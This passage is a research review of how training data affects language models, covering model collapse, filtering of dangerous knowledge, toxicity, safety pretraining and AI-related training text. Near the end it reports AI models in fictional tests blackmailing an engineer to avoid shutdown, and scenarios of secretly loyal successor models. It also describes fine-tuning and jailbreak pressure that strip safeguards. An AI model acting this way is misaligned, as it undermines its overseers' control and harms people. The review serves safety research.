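A more realistic test is to add some generated text to a large corpus and train once. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. Their human text was unfiltered web text from Common Crawl. A 7-billion-parameter model produced the generated text by rewriting web pages, either in clear, Wikipedia-like prose or as questions and answers, and by writing new "textbooks" on topics taken from the web.

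At the larger data sizes, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds web text reached a given prediction error with one-fifth to one-tenth as much training as web text alone. Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on web text. Textbooks alone did notably worse than web text, and a mixture with two-thirds textbooks also did worse. A mixture with one-third textbooks began to outperform web text after about 20 billion tokens.

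In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text settled at around 30%. The best share of textbooks was often below 5% for the smaller models and datasets, and rose with model and dataset size.

One plausible reason for the difference is that a rewritten page keeps the facts of its source, while a textbook written from a topic depends on what the generator learned in training. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was better training data than text from a 3-billion-parameter model, but a 70-billion-parameter model brought no further gain and did worse at the Wikipedia-like rewriting.

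These results count against a broad reading of the theorem that even 1% of generated data can stop a model from improving. Kang and colleagues saw no such limit with rewritten text, either in the range they tested or in their projections for much larger datasets. The textbook results were closer to what the theorem predicts. However, the comparison with unfiltered web text favours rewriting, which also removes clutter and bad prose. The gain might be smaller against a carefully filtered corpus. The experiment also covered only one round of training, so it cannot show what would happen if the new models rewrote web text to train later models.

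The evidence that human work is better training data is mixed. The best corpus was mostly human text, and its rewritten part was also based on web pages. But the benefit came from ordinary web pages, and there was no sign that the text had to be professional, recent or licensed.

### Attempts to delay or prevent collapse

In *ForTIFAI*, Zibakhsh Shabgahi, Aghazadeh and colleagues (2025) changed the training procedure instead of the data. They observed that a model assigns higher probabilities to tokens in its own output than to those in unfamiliar text. In standard training, the loss for each token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Their method sets the loss to zero whenever p is above a threshold, such as 0.9, so the model learns only from tokens it did not predict with high confidence. This gives rare patterns more influence.

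They tested the method over six stages on models including a Llama model with about a billion parameters. They added new human text at every stage, but its share of the corpus fell from 100% to about 15%. The researchers report that models trained this way tolerated more than 2.3 times as much generated data before collapse began. Parker (2026) describes the same method and result in a news article, *AI Could Degrade by Learning from Other AIs*, and reports that they were published in the journal *npj Artificial Intelligence*.

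The team designed the test to reflect real conditions, but it was harsh in one respect. At every stage, the latest model rewrote the entire previous corpus, including the human text, and the researchers discarded the originals. Even so, they could not reliably produce collapse in fewer than six stages.

Another much-reported result, that a little real data prevents collapse, comes from a proof about simple statistical models. *Lost in Retraining* (2025), by Jangjoo, Di Sarra, Marsili and Roudi, published in *Physical Review Letters* in 2026, concerns exponential families, a class of distributions that includes the Gaussian. According to King's College London's *Scientists come up with way to overcome AI data cannibalism*, standard training of these models on their own output always leads to collapse, but adding a single data point from outside the training loop prevents it.

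If 100 values generated from a bell curve have become identical, adding one outside value at a distance D from them gives the enlarged sample a variance of about D²/100, so the next model will again produce some variation. But a single value cannot show how varied the original data was, so avoiding total collapse is a much weaker result than preserving rare cases. Marsili, in an announcement from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, calls the process they studied "simple and stylised". It gives no basis for estimating how much human text a language model needs.

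### How much of the web is machine-written

The practical importance of these experiments depends partly on how much generated text developers collect unintentionally. The AI Downside's blog post *Model Collapse* (2026) summarises an estimate that the Pew Research Center published on 20 August 2026. Pew ran an AI detector on nearly half a million English-language web pages. About one in ten of the pages sampled in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI authorship, as did more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. The rate was about one in ten for .com addresses and one in a hundred for .edu and .gov.

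Druck and Smith (2026), in *RAG Collapse*, used the commercial detector GPTZero to classify the pages that ChatGPT cites. They classified 38.9% as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. These figures include pages that the detector labelled "mixed", some of which people may have partly written. Their questions leaned heavily towards comparisons of products, brands and places, for which the share was higher than for general advice. Druck and Smith work at Graphite, which has a tool for tracking chatbot prompts.

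Detectors miss some machine-written pages and wrongly flag some human ones, and these false alarms matter most when the true share of machine-written pages is low. Suppose a detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. If it flags 10% of all pages, the true share is (10 − 5)/(80 − 5), or about 7%. If it wrongly flags only 1% of human pages, the true share is about 11%. If the detector flags 35% of newer pages, the true share is 40% with the 5% false-alarm rate and about 43% with the 1% rate, so false alarms alone are unlikely to explain Pew's higher figure.

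A detector that flags only one in a hundred .edu and .gov pages cannot be wrongly flagging much more than 1% of the human-written pages among them, although it could do worse on other kinds of writing. Druck and Smith say that detectors can be accurate on purely machine-written text, but that people can easily fool them and that text from unfamiliar models also causes errors. Researchers know less about how detectors perform on machine drafts that a person has edited.

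None of these figures measures the share of generated text in a training corpus. Developers discard most of the pages they collect, and they can still use copies of the web from before 2022. Filtering might even raise that share if developers train the quality classifier partly on chatbot conversations, as Olmo 3's developers did.

### Answers built on self-written sources

Generated text can also affect a system without any retraining. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches for relevant documents and adds them to the model's input before the model answers. Druck and Smith tested what happens when some of those documents are articles based on the model's own earlier answers.

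The researchers began with real web pages that ChatGPT or Google's AI Overviews had cited for a question. A model answered the question ten times from those pages. The researchers then had the model expand one or more answers into online articles, put the articles among the sources and repeated the process. In one version, the new articles replaced all the sources at once, and in another they replaced one source per round. In the most realistic version, the articles joined a pool that also held the original pages, and a search tool chose which passages the model saw.

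The researchers counted answers to a list question as collapsed when all ten named the same items, and answers to other questions as collapsed when every pair they sampled were paraphrases. Across 1,019 questions and models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 1,216 of 1,528 simulations (79.6%) ended in collapse. About 8% had already met the definition before any self-written article was added. In the largest run of the search version, the share of the 742 list questions with collapsed answers rose from 7% to 74%. When the researchers added no self-written articles, the answers did not collapse.

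One question asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch. At first, half of the answers mentioned the streamer xQc. After five rounds, every answer did, and none mentioned Ninja, whom many early answers had named. Different names survived in repeated runs. The process resembles the chance loss of words described by the simplest theorems, but the model's preferences made it much faster. When the sources included a single self-written article, 23% of list questions collapsed in the next round, compared with 29% when all the sources were self-written.

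The model cited its own articles 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% and human-written pages 7.4%. Its own articles tended to answer the question more directly, but the gap remained large when the researchers compared only articles that scored equally well on directness, organisation and relevance. About 40% of the original pages were AI-generated, yet only about 3% of list questions had collapsed at the start. In these tests, the problem came more from the model reading its own answers than from AI-generated text in general. Druck and Smith did not test the effect of continually adding articles by other models.

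The simulations probably overstate how fast collapse would happen on the real web, because no new outside articles arrived and the self-written ones were always available. Real search engines may also filter out near-duplicates. Unlike collapse through training, this kind doesn't change the model's weights, so removing the self-written articles should restore the original variety. But they may be hard to detect, especially if a person rewrites a chatbot's list in their own words.

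### Why deployed models have kept improving

None of these studies documents collapse in a deployed model, and Druck and Smith say they have not proved that it is happening in commercial systems. Meanwhile, developers have used more generated data and their models have become much more capable. In the NVIDIA report *NeMo Data Designer*, Greco, Mulepati and colleagues (2026) describe generated data as central to every stage of language model development. They say that rewritten and augmented web text commonly supplies tens of billions to trillions of tokens in pretraining.

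This is compatible with the collapse experiments because developers usually control what a model generates and which examples they train on. With NVIDIA's tool, for instance, a user who wants examples of database queries can specify a range of database layouts, and the software samples from that range. A model writes a request and a matching query. A program checks that the query is valid, another model scores it, and the software rejects examples that fail. The user inspects a small batch and revises the instructions before generating the full dataset.

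Each step brings in something from outside the loop. The chosen range of layouts keeps the generator from repeating the cases it would otherwise produce most often, and the program that checks the query does not share the generator's biases. The protection is weaker where the only check is another model's assessment, since the two models may make the same errors. The report is a developer's account of its own product, so it is better evidence of how people use such checks than of how many errors get through.

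*Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that filtering generated data by the model's own confidence can prevent collapse under the paper's assumptions. It is unclear how far this result applies in practice. In the eigenvalue experiment described with the theorems, the network's own ranking of its answers did not help. Confidence can also reflect how common a case is, so keeping only confident answers might remove the unusual cases that most need protection.

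The continued progress of commercial models shows that generated data need not ruin them, but it doesn't rule out some loss. Better training methods could greatly improve a model even as its output became less varied. Detecting that loss would require comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained without the generated data, and commercial developers rarely publish such comparisons.

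### Losses that ordinary tests can miss

Most capability tests have one right answer per question, so they reveal little about variety. Ten sensible answers to a request for book recommendations can each earn full marks even if they all name the same books. In the RAG experiments, the model that judged the sources rated self-written articles as accurate as the original pages, so an accuracy check would not have revealed that the answers were about to converge.

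The same can happen inside a model during repeated training. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) reports that the range of a model's predictions and its coverage of rare cases can shrink while loss, perplexity and accuracy look stable or even improve. In their survey *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, Xie and Hu (2026) suggest watching for frequent words becoming more probable, fewer distinct phrases and worse results on rare subjects. These signs are easy to measure. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026), for example, uses counts of distinct one-, two- and three-word sequences alongside perplexity to compare models retrained with 0%, 10% and 100% real data.

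Xie and Hu also call recovery from collapse nearly impossible. That may be true of a model that can learn only from its own output, but a developer who has kept an earlier model or corpus can go back to it. The greater danger is that nobody notices the loss and the developer doesn't keep the old material.

Very little of this work measures safety. Shumailov and colleagues argue that rare events matter for fairness because they often concern marginalised groups, but their language experiment measured how well models predicted Wikipedia articles. The *ForTIFAI* tests cover arithmetic, grammar, common sense and memory for facts. Kang and colleagues list the lack of in-depth safety evaluation as a limitation of their study.

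Training on generated data could make a model more or less safe. A model that rewrites web pages may tone down abuse or leave out dangerous instructions, so the next model trains on less of both. It may also add its own biases and false statements, or pass on traits that no reader would notice in the text. Kang and colleagues name bias and inaccuracy as risks of generated data but did not audit their corpus for either. They found that a 30% share of generated data gave the lowest prediction error, but the safest share could be quite different.

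## Experiments that remove or add harmful material in pretraining

To study safety directly, researchers train models on corpora that contain different amounts of harmful material and then test how the models behave.

Early work dealt mainly with toxic text, meaning rude, abusive or hateful text. Longpre and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, found that filtering for quality improved models' scores on standard tests, even though it left less text to train on, and that filtering for toxicity made models less likely to write abuse. According to Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, toxicity filtering also made them worse at recognising abuse and at answering questions on most subjects. Later experiments suggest that removing harmful material works well against some kinds of harm and badly against others.

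### Removing dangerous knowledge

Developers usually deal with dangerous questions in post-training by teaching the model to refuse, but the dangerous knowledge stays in the weights. This is a particular weakness in open-weight models because anyone can download the weights, further training can weaken or remove the refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether filtering training data could keep a model from learning biology relevant to weapons. They trained several models of the same design from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and on 550 billion tokens of text, and varied how strictly they filtered this material out.

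The full filter has two stages. A program first searches each document for terms on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Documents with fewer than two of these terms stay in the corpus, and about 92% of the pretraining documents passed this way. A small classifier then estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted material, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. This second stage allows ordinary biology documents that happen to use the same words to stay in the corpus. Together, the two stages took less than 1% of the computation used in training.

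The stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document with two or more blocklist terms. This removed 8.4% of documents in the main part of pretraining and 9.4% in the last 50 billion tokens, which contained more specialised and instructional text. A milder version used the classifier only in that last phase, where it removed 5.0% of documents. The filters mainly targeted scientific writing, which would score well on most measures of data quality, so any gain in safety came from removing good data.

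O'Brien and colleagues asked the models about facts that are harmless in themselves but tend to go with dangerous expertise. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the standard multiple-choice test, compared with 25% for guessing at random among the four options. The team therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, the model rated each answer separately, without seeing the alternatives. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and scored well below the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version. Circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal processing of chosen subjects, lowered multiple-choice scores further. The team found no noticeable loss from filtering in common sense, reading or the 53 non-biology subjects of a general knowledge test.

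The main advantage of filtering was how long its effect lasted. When O'Brien and colleagues tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the removed subject, the filtered models still resisted substantially after about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the post-training safeguards withstood. Further training on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not restore the removed knowledge in the filtered models. The researchers acknowledge that 300 million tokens is not much by the field's standards, but they expect a shortage of accurate text on the subject to be a bigger obstacle to misuse than the cost of computing.

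Filtering removes knowledge from a model, but the model can still use that knowledge if it is supplied in the prompt. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 1,000 questions meant to be easy for a non-expert who had the relevant scientific abstract. Filtered and unfiltered models both did well when given the abstract, so a filtered model with a search tool could still use whatever the tool finds. Adding circuit breaking reduced this problem, but no combination of safeguards withstood further training combined with supplied information. A company that keeps its weights private could make use of this limit by giving a filtered model access to a restricted library only when it serves vetted users.

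O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about the subject to the corpus to make the models harder to retrain. This helped little, and fine-tuning on the false documents often raised the filtered models' scores. The team suspects that text resembling biology taught the models to guess better.

These were fairly small base models, and the questions measured only a proxy for dangerous knowledge. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, studied whether filtering weakens as models grow. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and trying to preserve knowledge of biology. They measured the damage by how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model that predicted medical text equally badly. Matching the largest filtered model took about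 one-thirtieth of its training computation when they had removed whole documents, and one seven-thousandth when they had removed individual tokens. Both gaps widened with model size.

Removing individual tokens works better than removing whole documents because models can learn a good deal from short passages. GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases quoted in English documents. A document filter must either leave such fragments in or discard the useful text around them. In Rathi and Radford's method, a classifier labels each token, and training then skips medical tokens or replaces them with a blank. The resulting models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss in other subjects.

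However, token filtering is less effective when it starts partway through pretraining. *DETER* (2026), which studies ways of making a model harder to retrain on an unwanted subject, attributes this result to Rathi and Radford. It is also unclear how well the method carries over to models of biological sequences. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that later training on excluded material improved some of the unwanted abilities of Evo 2, a model of genetic sequences. The effect of the original filter is unknown because there is no unfiltered version of Evo 2 to compare it with.

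A method that durably removes one subject can remove others. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) objects that a list of keywords is enough to remove particular facts or historical events from a corpus, and that classifiers can remove whole viewpoints. Someone who filters a public dataset can also influence other developers' models without their knowledge. Better filters make this objection stronger, which is a reason for developers to publish what they remove. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading developers had mentioned filtering for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed or how well the filtering worked.

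### Varying the share of unsafe images

*No Safe Dose* (Friedrich, Helff and colleagues, 2026) is a dose-response study of how the effect of unsafe images changes with their share of the training data. The researchers trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter image generator on datasets with different shares of unsafe images, such as violence, nudity or hate imagery. An automatic classifier had flagged 96,000 of their 7.94 million images, or 1.2%, as unsafe. The researchers removed these for the 0% condition and duplicated some of them to reach 5% and 9.6%. They used no illegal images, which auditors have found in some public datasets.

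Each finished model produced 10,000 pictures, which the classifier then judged.

| Unsafe share of training images | Corpus size | Unsafe share of output |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.9 million | 16.6% |
| 1.2% | 7.9 million | 20.6% |
| 5% | 8.2 million | 25.5% |
| 9.6% | 8.6 million | 26.4% |
| 1.2% | 1 million | 21.5% |
| 9.6% | 1 million | 26.2% |

Unsafe output rose as the training data included more unsafe images, then levelled off. Comparisons with the two smaller corpora separate the effect of the proportion of unsafe images from the effect of their number. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe output when they were among 7.9 million pictures and 26.2% when they were among 1 million. The proportion therefore mattered more than the number when the length of training was fixed. Filtering did not measurably reduce picture quality.

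These rates don't reflect everyday use, because nine-tenths of the test prompts were attempts to obtain unsafe pictures. With harmless prompts, the classifier flagged about 1% of the output regardless of what the training data had contained. A developer who tested only ordinary requests would therefore see no benefit from filtering.

The most surprising figure is the 16.6% at zero contamination. The classifier may have missed unsafe images in the corpus, but when Friedrich and colleagues retrained the model after removing every image that any of four classifiers had flagged, the rate fell only to 13.6%. They concluded that the model was probably composing unsafe scenes from safe parts. A generator that can draw people, knives and red liquid can combine them into a violent picture, and filtering out all three would ruin the product.

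The corpora in the table consisted of AI-generated images, so the researchers also trained a model on 1.5 million real images from the web that had passed the same filter. That model's rate was higher, at 23.1%. This is only weak evidence that AI-generated data is safer, because the real and generated images differed in many ways besides their origin.

Part of the remaining risk depends on the text encoder, the component that turns a prompt into numbers that guide image generation. With no unsafe training images, the rate was 14.7% with the widely used encoder CLIP and 9.6% with SafeCLIP, a version trained to suppress unsafe meanings. Switching to SafeCLIP therefore reduced the rate more than filtering did with either encoder.

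Later training undid some of the benefit. Friedrich and colleagues fine-tuned every model on a small set of attractive pictures, all of which the four classifiers had rated safe. Unsafe output rose in every model, and at full corpus size it rose most in the cleanest one, from 16.6% to 25.3%. The gap between the cleanest and most contaminated models shrank from 9.8 percentage points to 6.9. They suggest that fine-tuning made the models more capable and their pictures more realistic, which would make unsafe scenes easier to produce and recognise.

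The effect also varied by type of content. The output of nudity and sexual images closely followed the share of unsafe images in training, while the output of hate and self-harm images showed no clear relation to it. This is probably because a model must learn the specific appearance of nudity, whereas a picture can convey hatred by arranging ordinary things. Weapons and drugs made up 37.5% of the unsafe training images at the original dose but accounted for only 0.8 of the 4.1 points that the unsafe images added. A filter that removes the most common unsafe images may therefore miss those that add most to unsafe output.

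### Toxic text that made toxicity easier to remove

Li, Chen and colleagues instead added harmful material. They mixed posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, into about 20 billion tokens of cleaned web text, varying the share of 4chan posts from 0% to 25% of the corpus. They trained two one-billion-parameter models on each mixture. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, the models with more 4chan posts also trained on more text overall.

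The models trained on more 4chan text generally wrote more abuse, but methods for reducing toxicity also worked better on them. The table gives toxicity scores out of 100 on two sets of prompts; lower is better.

| Treatment after pretraining | ToxiGen, clean corpus | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, clean corpus | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 |
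| Instruction to be respectful | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 |

Steering changes the network's internal activity while it generates text. Researchers find a direction in that activity that corresponds to toxicity and push the network away from it. In these experiments, steered models were least toxic when about 10% of the pretraining data was 4chan text, and became more toxic again above that level.

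Li, Chen and colleagues explain the result by what they call entanglement. A network represents concepts as directions in a space, and it has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. The entanglement of a concept i is its largest overlap with any other concept j:

E = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

where each v is an arrow of length 1 and the dot product is the cosine of the angle between two arrows. At a right angle the overlap is 0, so the network can move away from one concept without disturbing the other. At 30 degrees it is 0.87, and suppressing toxicity would also suppress most of whatever lies next to it, perhaps medical terms or slang.

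In a toy network with 12 concepts and only 4 dimensions, a concept that was rare in the training data overlapped heavily with others, and the overlap fell as the researchers added examples of it. In the larger models, they measured this overlap only indirectly, by training simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the network's internal activity. The classifiers were about one percentage point more accurate on average in the model with 25% 4chan text, and more parts of that network yielded very accurate classifiers. These results are consistent with the explanation but do not prove it.

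Steering makes a model worse at predicting ordinary text, and strong steering harmed the 4chan model's predictions considerably more than the clean model's. Medium steering of the 4chan model did about as much damage as strong steering of the clean model, so comparing those two is fairer. In that comparison, the 4chan model did far better on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly worse on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). At lighter settings, it did better on ToxiGen and about equally well on RealToxicityPrompts, with less damage to its predictions. With plain fine-tuning on example answers, its advantage was only about two points on each set.

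Nearly any quality filter would reject the 4chan posts, so in this case worse data led to a safer finished model. But the benefit depends on the later steering. Without it, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can leave the steering out.

O'Brien and colleagues propose reconciling these results with their own by distinguishing knowledge, such as precise scientific facts found in a small part of the corpus, from a propensity, such as being abusive or going along with a harmful request. A model that has never encountered a fact cannot state it, whether or not it recognises the subject as dangerous. Abuse takes no special information, and a model can only avoid it reliably if it can tell abuse from other text. Rathi and Radford's work supports the distinction, since their filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than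 an unfiltered model did. The contrast between nudity and hate in the image experiment also loosely supports it. The explanation remains a hypothesis, because nobody in these studies removed both kinds of material from the same corpus and compared the results.

### Rewriting and labelling harmful text

A developer can change how harmful text is presented instead of removing it or leaving it as it is. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) rated web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite the moderately harmful ones with explanations and warnings, producing about 100 billion tokens. They used the worst pages to generate short moral lessons and conversations in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. They also scattered a warning tag through harmful passages so that the model learned to associate the tag with harm. When the model generates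 text, the software compares several possible continuations and discards the half most likely to lead to the tag.

The team trained 1.7-billion-parameter models in this way and then gave them all conventional safety training, after which every model refused nearly all harmful requests. Differences appeared after the team fine-tuned the models on harmless school mathematics problems.

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests the model complied with after mathematics training |
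|---|---|
| Original web text | 38.8% |
| Only the text rated safest | 43.8% |
| Safest text plus rewritten pages | 33.6% |
| The same plus refusals | 25.1% |
| The same plus moral lessons | 20.0% |
| The same plus warning tags | about 8% |

Keeping only the safest text made the model slightly worse than not filtering at all, which fits the view that a model needs examples of harmful requests to learn to refuse them. The tags had to be present from the start of pretraining; when the researchers introduced them only in fine-tuning, the rate was about 30%.

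An AI model wrote the text that brought these gains, which shows that safer pretraining data need not come from new human work, though the experiment didn't test whether human authors would have done worse. Rewriting can lose information. In one example, a page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, became a conversation between a parent and child. Its opening explains that lynching was wrong and connected to racism, but mentions only a picture "from a long time ago". A model cannot work out rare facts like the place and date for itself.

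Another group, O'Brien and colleagues, tested several of the resulting models and found them less robust than the table suggests. The filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than unfiltered ones.

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, used the same materials to study timing. They trained models on safe text alone for the first 0%, 20%, 60% or 100% of 600 billion tokens, then added the rewritten and labelled text. With ordinary text generation, the base models that received this text after 20% or 60% of training were the safest, and the model trained only on safe text was the least safe. After fine-tuning on mathematics, adding it after 20% worked best. When the researchers used the warning tags to steer the output, adding it from the beginning worked better, presumably because the model had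 longer to learn what the tags meant.

Knowledge filtering, by contrast, is less effective if it starts late, because a model cannot easily unlearn a fact, though it can learn good conduct after general language. Sam and colleagues also found that the model trained with safety material from the start answered 12.7% of trivia questions correctly, compared with 6.0% for the one trained only on safe text. Models that started on the rewritten material earlier had also seen more of it, so the effects of timing and quantity are hard to separate. But safety did not rise steadily with quantity, which suggests that timing had its own effect.

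Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, rewrote only part of each passage. They kept an unsafe opening and had a stronger model write a safe 128-token continuation, to train the first model to turn away from harmful material. Another model judged the continuations, including those generated by the model being trained, and the training rewarded the better ones.

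The full method raised the average safety score of an existing 1.4-billion-parameter model from 76.9 to 91.1 out of 100. More training on a heavily filtered web corpus, without the method, left the score at 77.0, and training on less filtered text lowered it to 75.5. In this experiment, teaching the model how to handle the text affected safety much more than filtering the text did, although the extra training was too brief to show how much training on clean data from the start could help.

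When Tan and colleagues trained models from scratch, the safety score rose from 85.2 with standard training to 96.7 with rewritten text and 97.5 with the full method. A safety score is informative only alongside a measure of whether the model is useful. The model with standard training scored higher on safety than the existing model, but in comparisons of writing quality its text beat the existing model's only 1.3% of the time. Rewriting alone raised that to 1.6%, and the full method raised it to 32.4%. One experimental variant produced meaningless strings of words, which the judge accepted as safe.

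The same team trained another version for factual accuracy and raised its accuracy score from 42.3 to 57.6. Neither the safety training nor the accuracy training produced the other's gain. This is direct evidence that training data can make a model more reliable without making it safer.

### Harmful abilities from harmless data

A model trained on a corpus with no harmful text can still be able to do harm. *Beyond Safe Data* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) shows this using invented drugs and effects. The training text described which drug caused which effect, and it also included questions that started from an effect and asked for a drug that would produce it. Text counted as harmful only if it told someone which drug would cause a chosen injury. A warning that a drug can cause heart failure counted as harmless, because patients need to know about side effects.

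A 135-million-parameter model trained on the data with all the harmful text removed still gave harmful answers 30.6% of the time under one kind of pressure to ignore its safety training, and 43.2% of the time after harmless fine-tuning. It had learned from the remaining warnings that a certain drug causes heart failure, and from harmless questions how to reason from an effect to a drug. Rewriting the harmful text as warnings instead of removing it raised the rates to 43.0% and 62.0%. Removing every mention of an injury brought both rates close to zero, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73% to 54%.

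This result limits what can be concluded from the success of filtering in *Deep Ignorance*. Removing a fact works if the model cannot reconstruct it from the rest of the corpus, and a model that reasons better can reconstruct more. O'Brien and colleagues deliberately removed too much rather than too little, which guards against reconstruction but also removes some useful biology. A stronger model might need a wider filter, which would remove more of it.

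Li, Tang and colleagues instead trained the model to check its own output. After every hundred words or so of pretraining text, they inserted a label from a small safety classifier rating the preceding passage. A model trained on this text also labels its own output as it writes, and stops when it labels a passage unsafe. In the invented world, this reduced the two rates of harmful answers to 7.6% and 2.2%, with 75% accuracy on legitimate questions.

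They repeated the experiment with 1.7-billion-parameter models and 100 billion tokens of real web text. The new model caught 91% of unsafe answers, compared with 80% for a model that learned the habit only in post-training, but it raised slightly more false alarms. After deliberately harmful fine-tuning, it complied with 7% of harmful requests, while a conventional model and the one from *Safety Pretraining* both complied with more than 75%.

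The 7% rate holds only if the company running the model mixes some safety examples into any customer's fine-tuning data and prompts the model to begin each answer with a verdict. When the researchers removed both measures, as anyone who downloaded the weights could, the rate rose to 79.5%.

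## Experiments in which small or hidden features of data change conduct

A filter for harmful text would probably let through a film plot about a rebellious computer, faulty code or a list of numbers. In several experiments, training on such material changed a model's behaviour on subjects the material did not cover. Researchers call the bad outcomes misalignment, meaning the model acts against its developers' intentions or people's interests.

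### Text about AI

Language models learn from a great deal of writing about AI, including science fiction and research on how AI might go wrong. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this writing affects how a model behaves.

Researchers compared four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens of text. The first was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they used a blocklist to remove text about AI, about 9% of the pretraining data. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus machine-written documents about AI, which made up about 1% of the total. One model's documents showed AI behaving well in high-stakes situations, and the other's showed it behaving badly. Some of the documents resembled news articles or research papers, and others were science fiction.

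The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one, a model designing its successor can make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the scenarios. The team generated no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to them.

| Training text | Bad action chosen, questions with matching documents | Bad action chosen, other questions |
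|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

A model that answered at random would choose the bad action half the time, so a rate of 45% or 51% is not evidence of a hostile model. The reductions are more informative. Removing text about AI lowered the rate, which suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes a model more likely to choose badly. However, the blocklist also removed neutral and favourable writing. Adding good examples lowered the rate much further. Many of those documents described an AI that considered the bad action and decided against it, whereas the filtered model had seen little about such decisions.

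Tice and colleagues then gave all four models the same post-training, including 2.15 million example conversations. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on ordinary text chose the bad action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI. The model trained on documents about badly behaved AI also did better than the ordinary one. The researchers suggest the same explanation as for the 4chan experiment, that early exposure to bad behaviour can make it easier to remove later. But some of the models that received the documents about bad behaviour only near the end of pretraining were still worse than the ordinary model after post-training.

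Good documents also worked when the team added them only in the last 1% of base model training. The rate after post-training was then 15.2%, compared with 13.2% when the team used about ten times as many documents throughout. Models trained on these documents scored two to four percentage points lower on general ability tests. The team had the resources for only one training run per mixture, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The models also only had to choose between two written options, which is much simpler than acting on a real task over several hours.

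### Anthropic's account of blackmail by Claude

In 2025 Anthropic reported that models from several companies, including its own Claude, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in fictional tests to avoid being shut down. Anthropic's explanation, given in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), is that Claude's safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary chats, so when a test gave the model tools and a job, it acted on what it had learned in pretraining about how AI characters behave. The researchers say it "most likely" learned this from science fiction. In a post on X, quoted in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Traces Claude’s ‘Blackmail’ Behavior to Online AI Narratives*, the company blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

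Leistner (2026), in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*, reported that the company thought such stories had caused the behavior, but the evidence is indirect. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse in one test when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude, as if the model were playing a different character. Anthropic also trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and machine-written documents about Claude's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In a separate experiment, the benefits of training on documents about the constitution lasted through reinforcement learning. But good stories could help whatever the original cause was, and the company did not train a version of Claude without science fiction. Tice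 and colleagues' filtered model comes closer to that test, on a much smaller scale.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that examples showing the same good conduct can differ greatly in how much they improve a model's behavior. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting similar temptations reduced this only to 15%. Training it on examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasons reduced the rate to about 3%. Checking only the AI's actions in the examples would not have shown which set was better.

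In the most efficient dataset, users asked for advice about their own ethical dilemmas and Claude gave thoughtful answers, with no such temptations for the AI itself. Three million tokens of this data reduced misbehaviour to about 1%, as did 85 million tokens of the earlier kind. Claude had drafted the answers and then rewritten them to better fit the constitution, a standard set by people. Without the rewriting, the rate was 19%.

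### Narrow faults with broad effects

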